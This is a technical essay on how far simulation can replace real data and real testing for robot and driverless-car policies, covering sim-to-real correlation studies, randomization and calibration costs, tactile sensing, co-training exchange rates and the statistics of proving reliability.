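Simulator X is off by 20 points on every success rate but ranks the policies perfectly. Simulator Y's success rates are right on average, but it ranks policy B above policy A, so a developer who relied on it would ship the worse of the two. A's real success rate is 0.10 higher than B's, so the worst ranking violation is 0.10 for each of them and zero for the other policies, which averages 0.05.

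The correlation between simulated and real success rates is useful for choosing a policy, but not for estimating what a robot will cost to run. If a simulator overstates every policy's success rate by three percentage points, the correlation is still perfect. Yet if the simulated rate is 98% and the real rate is 95%, staff have to deal with 15 failures in every 300 picks instead of 6. At 300 picks an hour, that is nine more failures an hour.

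A correlation can also be high because the policies being compared differ widely. Almost any simulator will correctly rank policies that succeed 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, but it may put policies at 85%, 87% and 89% in any order. Chance also affects the results. If a policy with a true success rate of 80% is tested 20 times, its measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20}$, or about nine percentage points.

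### Four recent paired experiments

In a paired experiment, *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three policies in simulation and on a real robot, using a simulated scene that software had rebuilt from a short video of the robot's table. The two tasks were putting a block into a bowl and packing a banana and a peach onto a plate, with 15 trials per policy and task. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on the other, and the simulator made no errors in ranking the policies. But simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in five of the six comparisons. The sixth was a tie on the fruit task, for a policy that rarely completed it in either setting.

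With 15 trials, each success is worth 6.7 percentage points, so these differences amount to one or two trials. Five misses in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 32, which suggests that the simulator underestimates real performance. The ranking is weaker evidence, because a random ordering of three policies would be right one time in six on each task, and the policies' success rates were far apart. On the fruit task, for example, two policies trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations scored 80% and 27% on the real robot.

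In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) used a learned world model instead of a physics engine. They trained it on about 600 recordings per task of a person moving the robot. They tested four kinds of policy, including half-trained versions, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 positions in the world model and in reality.

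Simulated and physical scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, including those with the rope and the pile, which are difficult for rigid-body simulators. On three tasks the world model slightly overestimated performance, the opposite of the error in *DREAM*, so a buyer cannot correct simulated results by a standard amount. Agreement was easier to reach because the half-trained policies spread the scores over a wide range and the starting positions came from the same distribution as the world model's training data. The experiment does not test how accurate the world model is on layouts absent from its training data.

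A simulator can predict real performance without realistic images. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, built a deliberately plain simulator that runs fast and varies the scene, with 915 objects to pick, random textures and clutter. They sent four successive versions of one picking policy to an evaluator who had not seen the simulated scores. Results from 250 real runs and 5,000 simulated ones, apparently for each version, agreed closely. The finished policy picked up 83% of objects on the first attempt in reality and 80% in simulation. A version of π0.5, the large policy from the drawer example, scored 25% on a real arm and 21% in simulation.

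The blind evaluation makes this result more trustworthy than most, though it covers only one skill. The simulator also helped improve the policy. One version often gripped an object but barely lifted it. The team traced this problem to training recordings in which the hand paused after closing, deleted the motionless frames and got a better policy.

The broadest comparison is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026). It covers five policies, nine tabletop tasks and three existing simulators, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and checked whether each simulator still ranked the policies correctly.

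| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |

An MMRV of 0.128 means that, averaged across policies, the simulator's worst ranking mistake involved a real difference of almost 13 points. These figures are less certain than the number of runs suggests. Each policy had only 45 real runs per type of change, five on each of nine tasks, which leaves a standard error of up to seven points. With five policies, a random ranking would reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 on any single type of change about one time in nine (14 of 120 possible orders). VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its correlation was zero when the lighting and image quality changed.

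In one experiment the researchers replaced the banana in a picking task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The simulated success rates changed with each object, but the policies ranked in the same order. They conclude that the realism of the simulator matters more than matching the objects exactly. This seems at odds with the results of Cui and colleagues, whose plain simulator agreed well with reality. The likely explanation is that their policy depends less on how a scene looks, because it trained on recordings from 424 places and receives the point to grasp as a coordinate.

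Simulators can also mislead developers about a policy's weaknesses. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts, and visual changes had almost no effect. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most, so a developer who relied on it might spend the budget for new training data on the wrong problem. SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects.

Fine-tuning each policy on a few simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average Spearman correlation with real performance from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved its MMRV. The fine-tuning mainly accustomed the policies to how the simulator looks and moves, and some of them got worse at some tasks. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' pattern of weaknesses in simulation was less realistic than with no fine-tuning. The same real results were used to identify ten as the best number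 and to measure the match, so the match might be slightly worse for a new set of policies.

Each of these four experiments covers three to five kinds or versions of policy, all using grippers, and at most nine tasks. The policies also fail often; the picking policy of Cui and colleagues dropped or missed one object in six on its first attempt. A warehouse operator needs to know whether a robot succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time, and none of the four experiments shows that simulation can measure that difference. Replacing real tests with simulated runs also requires the simulated and real results to agree run by run.

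### What it costs to narrow the gap

The most common remedy is to randomize the simulator. The developer trains the policy across a range of frictions, weights, delays, textures and lighting, in the hope that the real values fall within those ranges. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.7, the policy in the bottle example learns to squeeze with at least 6.5 newtons, which is enough to hold the damp bottle. The extra computing costs little where physics simulation is inexpensive. The main difficulty is choosing the ranges. If the developer extends the friction range down to 0.1, the policy has to squeeze with almost 20 newtons, which may crush a carton of eggs. Developers can refine the method by training the policy to estimate friction and weight from the results of its recent movements, and to adjust.

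Randomization can cover more than physics. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) moves the object to be picked by up to 20 centimetres in each direction just as the simulated gripper arrives, so the recordings include the robot recovering from disruptions. Policies trained on these recordings had a 35% higher completion rate when somebody disturbed the real objects. Dong and colleagues also say that tuning the randomization ranges takes expertise and tedious trial and error. If tuning takes an engineer a week at $80 an hour, it adds $3,200 to the fixed cost of the simulation, five times what the drawer task cost to set up.

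Calibration works the other way round, by making the simulator more like one particular robot. An engineer replays real movements in the simulator, as Shi and colleagues did for the drawer task, and tunes the simulator until the average squared error

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \rVert^2$$

is small, where $s_t$ is the position of the robot and objects at step $t$. For their simple arm this was part of a single day's setup. But calibration ages. Joints loosen with wear and motors behave differently when hot, so the job has to be repeated, and a firm with 50 robots has 50 slightly different machines. Where the equations themselves are wrong, developers can train a neural network on the remaining errors. Researchers have done this for the air forces on fast drones, but it takes real recordings.

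Rebuilding the real scene in simulation mainly addresses differences in layout and appearance. Sato and colleagues needed a minute of video and about ten minutes of computing, plus time to calibrate the cameras and photograph each object. Their method so far handles only rigid objects on a fairly static table. The world model of Wang and colleagues also handles rope, but for each task one person spent about six hours collecting data, and training took about 18 hours on one H200 GPU. At $40 an hour for the robot station and $3 an hour for the GPU, that comes to just under $300 per task. The day of engineering for the drawer simulator cost $640, or $160 for each of its four tasks.

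Developers can also accept the gap between simulation and reality and train on a mix of simulated and real examples, which often gives better results than simulated examples alone.

### Does dexterity need touch?

Brooks criticizes the plan, which he attributes to the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla, to teach robots dexterity from videos of people using their hands. He argues that these data lack some of what a robot needs.

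Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language models after engineers had converted the raw signal into a form that kept what matters to people. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed so that distant listeners could understand a caller. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch, which human dexterity depends on. The hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and needs about four times as long. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

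If he is right, cheap simulation will not fill the gap either. Touch sensors record contact, which simulators get wrong most often, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated touch sensors tend to be idealised. Simulation may still help, since one group has refined an assembly policy that uses touch by training it in simulation.

The match video is weaker evidence than it seems, because the woman did light the match and had learned the task with touch before losing it. One reader of the essay objected that a machine that learns without touch from the start might find other cues. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against ordinary colour cameras used alone, not against other sensors. Another reader pointed out that sceptics once thought machines could not master language without experience of the world, but conceded that nobody has dexterity data on the scale of the internet.

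The most telling reply to Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company whom he cites in support. Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that robots trained by demonstration had no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch and a precision of one to three centimetres, and he proposed everyday challenges meant to be beyond them. Physical Intelligence took up the challenges, and its robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" such systems, and that more demonstrations had been enough. These results refute the claim that the tasks need force sensing, but they don't show general dexterity, because the robot that inserted the key had probably trained on those particular locks.

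Direct tests from 2026 show that touch sensing helps a lot on some tasks and not at all on others. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials on a real arm with two cheap pressure pads on its fingers. Every policy used scene cameras, and some also used a wrist camera, touch or both. The success rates below are for the three tasks tested with every combination, with 60 trials each.

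| Task | Scene cameras only | With wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Putting a plug in a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch beat the wrist camera on all three, although the lead on the plug was within the noise. For placing a rigid block in a box, which the cameras could see clearly, success was 60% with or without touch. Other researchers have also found that the effect of touch depends on the task. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), touch raised success from 15% to 75% in a kitchen test where a robot hand had to take salt that its fingers hid from view. In another system, adding touch to a policy that mainly decided where to reach lowered success from 95% to 82%.

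These results support Brooks's view that cameras miss something important, but count against his view that touch needs its own elaborate technology first. Yang and colleagues fed the pressure readings into the same network as the camera images, treating them as two extra images, and about 200 demonstrations per task were enough. *TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, reports that policies using different sensors all succeeded about 80% of the time at turning objects over, though one sensor had much finer resolution. In another test, the policy using the finer sensor did worse than one using cameras alone.

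Brooks's ten-year forecast looks too long now that humanoids have sorted brackets at Mercedes-Benz. But that was a proof of concept, and a metal bracket in an open bin is close to the rigid block in the box. For a marker in a bag or a plug in a socket, a policy trained from cameras alone, real or simulated, falls far short of the achievable success rate. Touch pads are cheap, but Yang and colleagues found that replacing a pad shifts the baseline reading, so a policy may need recalibrating every time one wears out.

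## How much real training data simulation can replace

A policy that works from cameras usually needs some real data, however much it practises in simulation. Shi and colleagues combined simulated practice with 50 real demonstrations of putting objects in a bowl, and the policy succeeded in 81% of real attempts, compared with 6% without the demonstrations. Most developers therefore train on both, and what they save depends on how many simulated examples it takes to replace a real one. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, that number ranged from one to more than a hundred, depending mostly on how much simulated data the developer already had.

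### How co-training works

Co-training means training one policy on simulated and real examples together. At each step the software draws a small batch of recorded moments, compares the action the policy would take with the recorded one, and adjusts the policy to shrink the error. The quantity it minimises is

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{real}},$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the average error on simulated examples, $L_{\text{real}}$ is the average error on real ones, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In practice the software draws each example from the simulated set with probability $\alpha$, which has the same effect. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, about 90 of every 100 examples in a batch are simulated.

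The weight need not match the relative sizes of the two sets. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a humanoid moves a cup from a plate to a table, with 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. Pooling them without weighting would give an $\alpha$ of 0.98. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, each real demonstration would count 50 times as much as each simulated one, and the policy would train on the same 20 recordings so often that it might memorise them. With an $\alpha$ of 0.999, it would rarely train on them.

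No formula gives the best value of $\alpha$, so developers train several policies with different values and test them on the real robot. For the cup, the best $\alpha$ was 0.99, with a 95% success rate. Values of 0.995 and 0.999 lowered success to as little as 60%, below the 65% of a policy trained on the real demonstrations alone. Shi and colleagues settled on 0.5 for putting objects in a bowl, which their large policy already did fairly well, and 0.95 for opening a drawer, which it could not do at all after training on 20 real demonstrations.

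The search takes robot time. Testing five values 20 times each takes 100 real trials, five times the number of demonstrations in the cup task. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* that the choice matters less when there is more simulated data.

### How many real demonstrations simulation saves

*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested co-training on a robot hand that picks objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorts them by colour. Every policy trained on the same 100 real demonstrations, and most also trained on about 1,500 simulated ones. The team made the simulated examples in four ways to separate the effects of two kinds of realism. *World grounding* means measuring the real cameras, belt and motors and adjusting the simulator to match. *Behaviour grounding*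 means adapting human demonstrations to make the simulated movements, instead of generating them with planning software. Each policy was tested in 50 real trials, 24 in familiar conditions and 26 with red light, a faster belt or new objects.

| Training data | Familiar conditions (of 24) | New conditions (of 26) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 16 | 10 | 52% |
| Plus 1,500 simulated, no grounding | 18 | 11 | 58% |
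| Plus 1,500 simulated, behaviour grounding only | 20 | 14 | 68% |
| Plus 1,500 simulated, world grounding only | 21 | 17 | 76% |
| Plus 1,500 simulated, both | 23 | 20 | 86% |

On average, world grounding added 18 percentage points to the success rate and behaviour grounding added 10. Simulated examples with neither kind of grounding added six points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 50 trials. Under red light, which no real demonstration included, the policy with both kinds of grounding succeeded in seven of eight trials and the policy with neither succeeded in none.

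The same team's larger model, which had already trained on other robots and tasks, gives enough figures to work out an exchange rate. With 100 real demonstrations it succeeded in 28 of 50 trials, and with 1,000 it succeeded in 41. With 100 real and 1,500 grounded simulated demonstrations it succeeded in 45. The simulated examples therefore did at least as much as the other 900 real ones, and the rate was

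$$\frac{1{,}500 \text{ simulated}}{900 \text{ real}} \approx 1.7 \text{ simulated examples per real one saved.}$$

At the drawer lab's $3.20 per demonstration, 900 real demonstrations would cost $2,880. Computing the simulated ones would cost a few dollars, but an engineer, at $640 a day, has to calibrate the cameras, belt and motors. For this task alone, simulation is cheaper only if the calibration takes less than four and a half days.

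The rate of 1.7 may be too favourable to simulation, because the team tried only two amounts of real data and success often levels off as demonstrations accumulate. Cowling trained policies to put a green ball in a basket (*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, 2026). The success rate of π0.5, the large policy from the drawer example, rose from 40% with 12 demonstrations to 70% with 25, then stayed near 70% up to 200. This plateau may be partly due to the training length, which was the same for every amount of data. If the sorting policy had levelled off at 300 real demonstrations, the simulated ones would have replaced only 200 real ones, and the rate would be 7.5 to one. Small tests add uncertainty. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten layouts, its scores differed by two successes on average.

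The rate can also be better than 1.7 when the simulator is good and the amounts of data are small. Liu and colleagues used a video model to make simulated images look more like the real camera's. A policy trained on 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 17 of 24 trials, compared with 16 for a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations. This suggests that each simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one, though the test was small.

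How the policy uses the simulator matters as well. RL-Co, the method that Shi and colleagues used for the drawer, begins with ordinary co-training. During the trial and error that follows, the policy keeps training on the real demonstrations so that it does not forget them. The quantity to minimise in this stage is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,L_{\text{real}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the simulated rewards rise and $\beta$ sets how strongly the real data holds the policy in place. With the same 20 real demonstrations of opening a drawer, the real success rates were:

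- 0% with the real demonstrations alone
- 10% with copied simulated demonstrations added
- 20% with recordings from a skilled simulated policy instead
- 65% with RL-Co

The last two used about the same amount of simulated experience. They probably differ because a policy practising for itself learns to recover from its own mistakes, while recordings of a skilled policy contain few mistakes. In the earlier cost calculation, RL-Co needed at most about 4.4 simulated hours for each real hour it saved.

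### Why the rate gets worse

The first simulated examples improve a robot's success rate far more than later ones do. Maddukuri and colleagues trained a robot arm to move objects from a kitchen counter to a sink. With 50 real demonstrations, it succeeded 44% of the time. Adding 500 simulated demonstrations raised that to 53%, and adding 10,000 instead raised it to 67%. The first 500 added 1.8 percentage points per hundred demonstrations, and the next 9,500 added about 0.15.

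Wei and colleagues measured the decline more precisely on a simple task, pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. For this part of the study they used a second simulator in place of the real robot, with different lighting and physics, so that they could test each policy 200 times. The policies' errors on new recordings from the second simulator closely followed a power law,

$$E \propto S^{-a} R^{-b},$$

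where $S$ is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and $R$ the number from the stand-in for reality. The exponents were $a = 0.332$ and $b = 0.397$ for the error that training minimises, and $a = 0.285$ and $b = 0.587$ for the error in the movements themselves.

The formula gives an exchange rate for the next demonstration. Keeping $E$ constant while changing both amounts slightly requires $a\,\Delta S/S = -b\,\Delta R/R$, so the number of simulated demonstrations that replaces one real one is

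$$\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{S}{R}.$$

The fraction $b/a$ is about 1.2 for the training error and 2.1 for the movement error, which gives the ranges below.

| Simulated demonstrations already in use | With 10 real | With 50 real | With 150 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12–21 | 2–4 | about 1 |
| 500 | 60–103 | 12–21 | 4–7 |
| 2,000 | 239–412 | 48–82 | 16–27 |
| 4,000 | 478–824 | 96–165 | 32–55 |

These numbers come from one task and one pair of simulators, and a small error does not guarantee success. But they show why published rates for replacing real data with simulated data differ so much. For a developer with 50 real demonstrations, each of the first hundred simulated ones replaces more real data than each one added after a few thousand. For the same reason, a developer who uses a tenth as many real demonstrations needs 16 to 115 times as many simulated ones.

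Computing costs alone would rarely be a reason to stop buying simulated data. At the drawer lab's prices, copied demonstrations stay cheaper until it takes about 700 of them to replace one real one, a ratio reached only in the bottom left corner of the table. For generated video, the limit is about ten clips per real demonstration, because a 20-second clip costs 31 cents at $55 per simulated hour.

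Wei and colleagues found that adding simulated demonstrations raised the success rate only up to a point. After that, it rose further only when they added data from the environment that stood in for the real world. On the real robot, a policy trained on ten real demonstrations alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best mixture of real and simulated demonstrations raised that to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised it from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulated data.

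To see why, the team looked for the training examples that most resembled each action the policy took. When the policy ran on the real robot, most of those examples were real, although it had trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. The simulated examples mattered when the block was somewhere that no real demonstration had covered. Once simulation has covered those positions, more of it adds little. The policy also has to learn how the real block slides, and the simulated block slides differently.

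They found that making the simulated images match the real ones perfectly lowered the success rate slightly. Because the physics differed, the simulated and real demonstrations called for different pushes, and the policy could no longer tell them apart. Labeling each example as simulated or real restored the performance. Perfectly matched images did help when the physics matched too.

### Real data as a complement

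Below the plateau, simulated data can substitute for real data. A developer with 50 real demonstrations of pushing the block can add simulated ones instead of collecting perhaps a hundred more real ones. At the plateau, real data becomes a complement to simulation, because only more real data helps. A developer with ten real demonstrations who needs better than 70% has to collect more, however cheap simulation becomes. The table also shows that simulated demonstrations keep more of their value when combined with more real ones.

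Cheaper simulation can even increase spending on real data. Suppose automating a small sorting job is worth $2,000 to a factory. If it takes 1,000 real demonstrations at $3.20 each, the job costs $3,200 and the factory doesn't do it. If 100 real demonstrations and a day of simulator setup are enough, the job costs $960, and the factory buys 100 real demonstrations it would not otherwise have bought.

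Simulated driving data is often made from real data, so the two grow together. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, rebuilt 100,000 recorded traffic scenes in three dimensions. The software moved the car off its recorded path, for example towards the edge of its lane, and simulated how the surrounding cars would react. A planning program then worked out a safe way to continue, and the software drew what the car's cameras would have seen. This produced up to 237,000 simulated scenes, many of them dangerous situations that human drivers rarely get into.

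Tian and colleagues scored driving policies on a benchmark of difficult scenes, using a measure that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. For one type of policy, adding simulated scenes to 10,000 real ones raised the score of a smaller version by 22% and a larger version by 12%. With all 100,000 real scenes, the gains were 22% and 15%. The gains did not shrink as real data increased, because the team kept the ratio of simulated to real scenes fixed and each new real scene provided new situations to vary in simulation.

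With the amount of real data fixed, the effect of adding simulated scenes depended on the type of policy. A policy that predicts a single path did best with about one simulated scene per real one, then got worse as more were added. Across many variations of the same scene, the right path may pass a stopped van on the left in one and on the right in another, and a policy that averages the two drives into the van. A policy that can represent several possible paths kept improving almost linearly over the range tested.

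These are benchmark scores, not results from the road. The benchmark's second stage also uses scenes rebuilt with the same kind of software as the simulated training data, which may favour policies trained on such images. The four policies tested gained between 0.8 and 5.3 points in the first stage, which uses only real recordings, and between 5.6 and 7.6 points in the second.

### The 100,000-year data gap

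All these experiments concern one task or one kind of driving. A general-purpose robot would need data on a vast number of tasks, and Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the cup experiment, argued in 2025 that robotics is about 100,000 years short. The number is a reading time. In round figures, a large language model trains on about 13 trillion words, and a person who reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping gets through 126 million words a year:

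$$\frac{13 \times 10^{12} \text{ words}}{126 \times 10^{6} \text{ words per year}} \approx 103{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

Robot recordings amount to a tiny fraction of a hundred thousand years (877 million hours). Collecting that much data by teleoperation would cost $88 billion at $100 per usable hour.

Reading time is only a rough way to compare robot data with text. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, while an hour of robot experience is a stream of images and movements, most of them nearly identical to the ones before. Developers also build many robot policies on top of models that have already learned from text and pictures. The figure is still useful for showing that teleoperation alone is unlikely to give robots as much training data as the web gave language models.

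The small amount of computing used to train robotics models also suggests that data is the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025 the largest models for handling objects trained on about 1% of the computing used by frontier models in other fields. Much of that 1% went into the language and vision models inside them. The most computing used for robotics training itself was about $10^{23}$ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of what a frontier model used. Some companies build both kinds of model, so they could have used more computing for robotics if it had helped. Epoch AI attributes the gap to scarce data and possibly to hardware limits.

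If Epoch AI is right, robots could improve quickly once data becomes available, because the computing to use it already exists. But its estimate leaves out the computing used for simulation. One of Nvidia's Cosmos world models, which supplied training data for a robot policy, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than any object-handling model in Epoch AI's data. The 1% figure may therefore understate how much of their computing developers use for robots. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it omits models such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, whose makers published too little to estimate from.

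Simulation is the most direct way to turn spare computing into data. At the lifting example's speed of 2,250 simulated hours per GPU-hour, 877 million hours of simulated physics would cost about $1.2 million. Generating that much video with the fast robot version of Cosmos 3 Nano, at $1.87 per hour of video, would cost $1.6 billion, and a million different tabletop scenes at $43 each would add $43 million. These costs are all far below $88 billion, so a well-funded company could fill Goldberg's gap with simulated hours. But those hours would be worth much less than real ones because of the falling exchange rate and the plateau.

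Recordings of people are another source of training data, and they contain real images and real physics. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, trained a two-armed robot on 500 simulated demonstrations and 500 recordings of people for each of four tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a drawer. The policy learned what real rooms look like from the recordings and which movements a robot arm can make from the simulator. After final training on 80 real demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 62.5% of trials in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 8.8% for a policy trained only on the real demonstrations.

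Recording people was about five times as fast as recording the robot. When Fang and colleagues gave each method the same collection time, the combination still beat the best single source by 35 percentage points, though they did not count the time to generate the simulated data because a computer did it in parallel. The result is better evidence for deliberately recording people than for learning from web video. The recordings included wrist and fingertip positions, and the camera was the same model as the robot's, held at roughly the height of its head. Web video has none of this, and neither it nor the recordings capture touch.

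Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. If the invented country's 100,000 warehouse robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record 730 million hours a year and reach 100,000 years of data in about 14 months. But nearly all of those hours would show a robot taking goods off a shelf. DYNA Robotics' 200,000 folded towels have the same limitation. Collecting varied data this way would require robots to be doing paid work in many different jobs, and data for those jobs is missing now.

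Robots at work also mostly record what they can already do. The useful data comes from their failures and from the corrections people make when they step in, and Physical Intelligence has trained a version of its policy on both. Working fleets make real data cheaper, because the customer is already paying for the robot's time. If a usable real hour costs $5 instead of $100, simulating a large policy at $14 an hour saves nothing, even if a simulated hour is as good as a real one. Simulation would then be worth most for tasks that no robot yet does for pay, and for situations nobody wants to happen for real, such as a robot colliding with a person.

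## How much real-world testing simulation can replace

Before a robot or a driverless car starts paid work, somebody has to show that it fails rarely enough, and the rarer the failure, the more trials that takes. Simulated trials can replace some of the real ones, and in one carefully controlled robot experiment they reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. Simulators are better at picking the best of several policies and at finding faults, but they cannot by themselves prove that a machine almost never fails.

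### Why proving reliability takes so many trials

Suppose a tester watches a robot make $n$ picks in a row without a failure. A robot that fails on a share $r$ of its picks would manage this with probability $(1-r)^n$. Once that probability falls to 5%, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $r$:

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

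The shortcut works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost −3 and, for small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$. If a warehouse wants 99.9% success, $r$ is 0.001 and it needs 3,000 picks without a drop.

The table shows what such runs cost at the $40 an hour assumed earlier for a robot and its operator. One column uses the drawer lab's pace of nearly five minutes a trial, and the other uses a warehouse line's pace of 300 picks an hour.

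| Success rate to prove | Trials without a failure | Cost at the lab's pace | Cost on a warehouse line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | $96 | $4 |
| 99% | 300 | $960 | $40 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | $9,600 | $400 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | $96,000 | $4,000 |

These are minimum numbers. If the robot fails once, the tester needs about $4.7/r$ trials, or 4,700 for the 99.9% claim. A robot only slightly better than the standard will usually fail the test. One that fails on 0.05% of picks, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 picks without a failure, and one that fails on 0.01% has a 74% chance. Retraining can also break a skill that used to work, so a cautious developer restarts the count with each new version of the policy. The trials also have to be a fair sample of the job, because 3,000 picks of the same shampoo bottle don't show whether the robot can pick up a bag of oranges.

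A real test of the 99.9% claim on the warehouse line takes ten hours, and most of the goods handled during the test still reach customers, so simulation can save little there. It can save much more where each trial is slow or where a failure injures somebody.

Road deaths are the extreme case. In 2016 the American research institute RAND took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than that, which matches the $3/r$ rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a safety driver in each at $25 an hour would cost $275 million in wages. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths,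 which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The 275 million miles looked unreachable when companies had to pay for every test mile, but passengers now pay for many of them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. But those miles were driven in a handful of cities with software that changed over several years, and an older version's record is only partial evidence about the current one.

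Milder events are more common than deaths, so testers can learn from them sooner. A European Commission paper from October 2026, listed on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, tested warning measures on recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance a car kept from the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the recordings show people driving, and a computer-driven car may crash for other reasons.

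### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A simulator can run the 3,000 picks overnight, but its success rate will be off by an unknown amount. A few real trials can measure that amount. The tester repeats each real trial in the simulator, with the same object in the same place, and then adds the average difference to the result of a much larger simulated test:

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{average real-minus-simulated difference}}$$

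Here $f$ is a simulated score, $Y$ is a real score, $N$ is the number of simulated trials in the large test, and $n$ is the number of real trials.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated picks. It also succeeds in 85 of 100 real picks and in 90 of the simulated copies of those 100. Simulation overestimates success on those picks by 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 87%. That is two points above the real result because the correction allows for the difficulty of the 100 picks. They seem to have happened to be slightly harder than usual, since the robot also did two points worse on them in simulation than it did overall.

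The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because any constant error in $f$ is added once and subtracted once. A bad simulator only makes the estimate noisier. The amount of noise that remains depends on $\rho$, the correlation between one policy's simulated and real scores across trials.

To get the most out of the method, the tester multiplies every simulated score by a weight $\lambda$. With unlimited simulated trials, the only noise left comes from the paired differences, and its variance per real trial is

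$$\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. The best weight is $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, which brings the variance down to $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)$. Real trials used alone have a variance of $\sigma_Y^2$, so each real trial goes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as far. With the weight left at 1, and real and simulated scores that vary equally, the factor is $1/(2-2\rho)$.

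| Correlation per trial ($\rho$) | Best weight | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 |

A correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real results saves only a quarter of the real trials, even with the best weight on the simulator. With a weight of 1, it saves none, and a lower correlation makes the estimate worse than real trials alone. Large savings start at a correlation of about 0.9.

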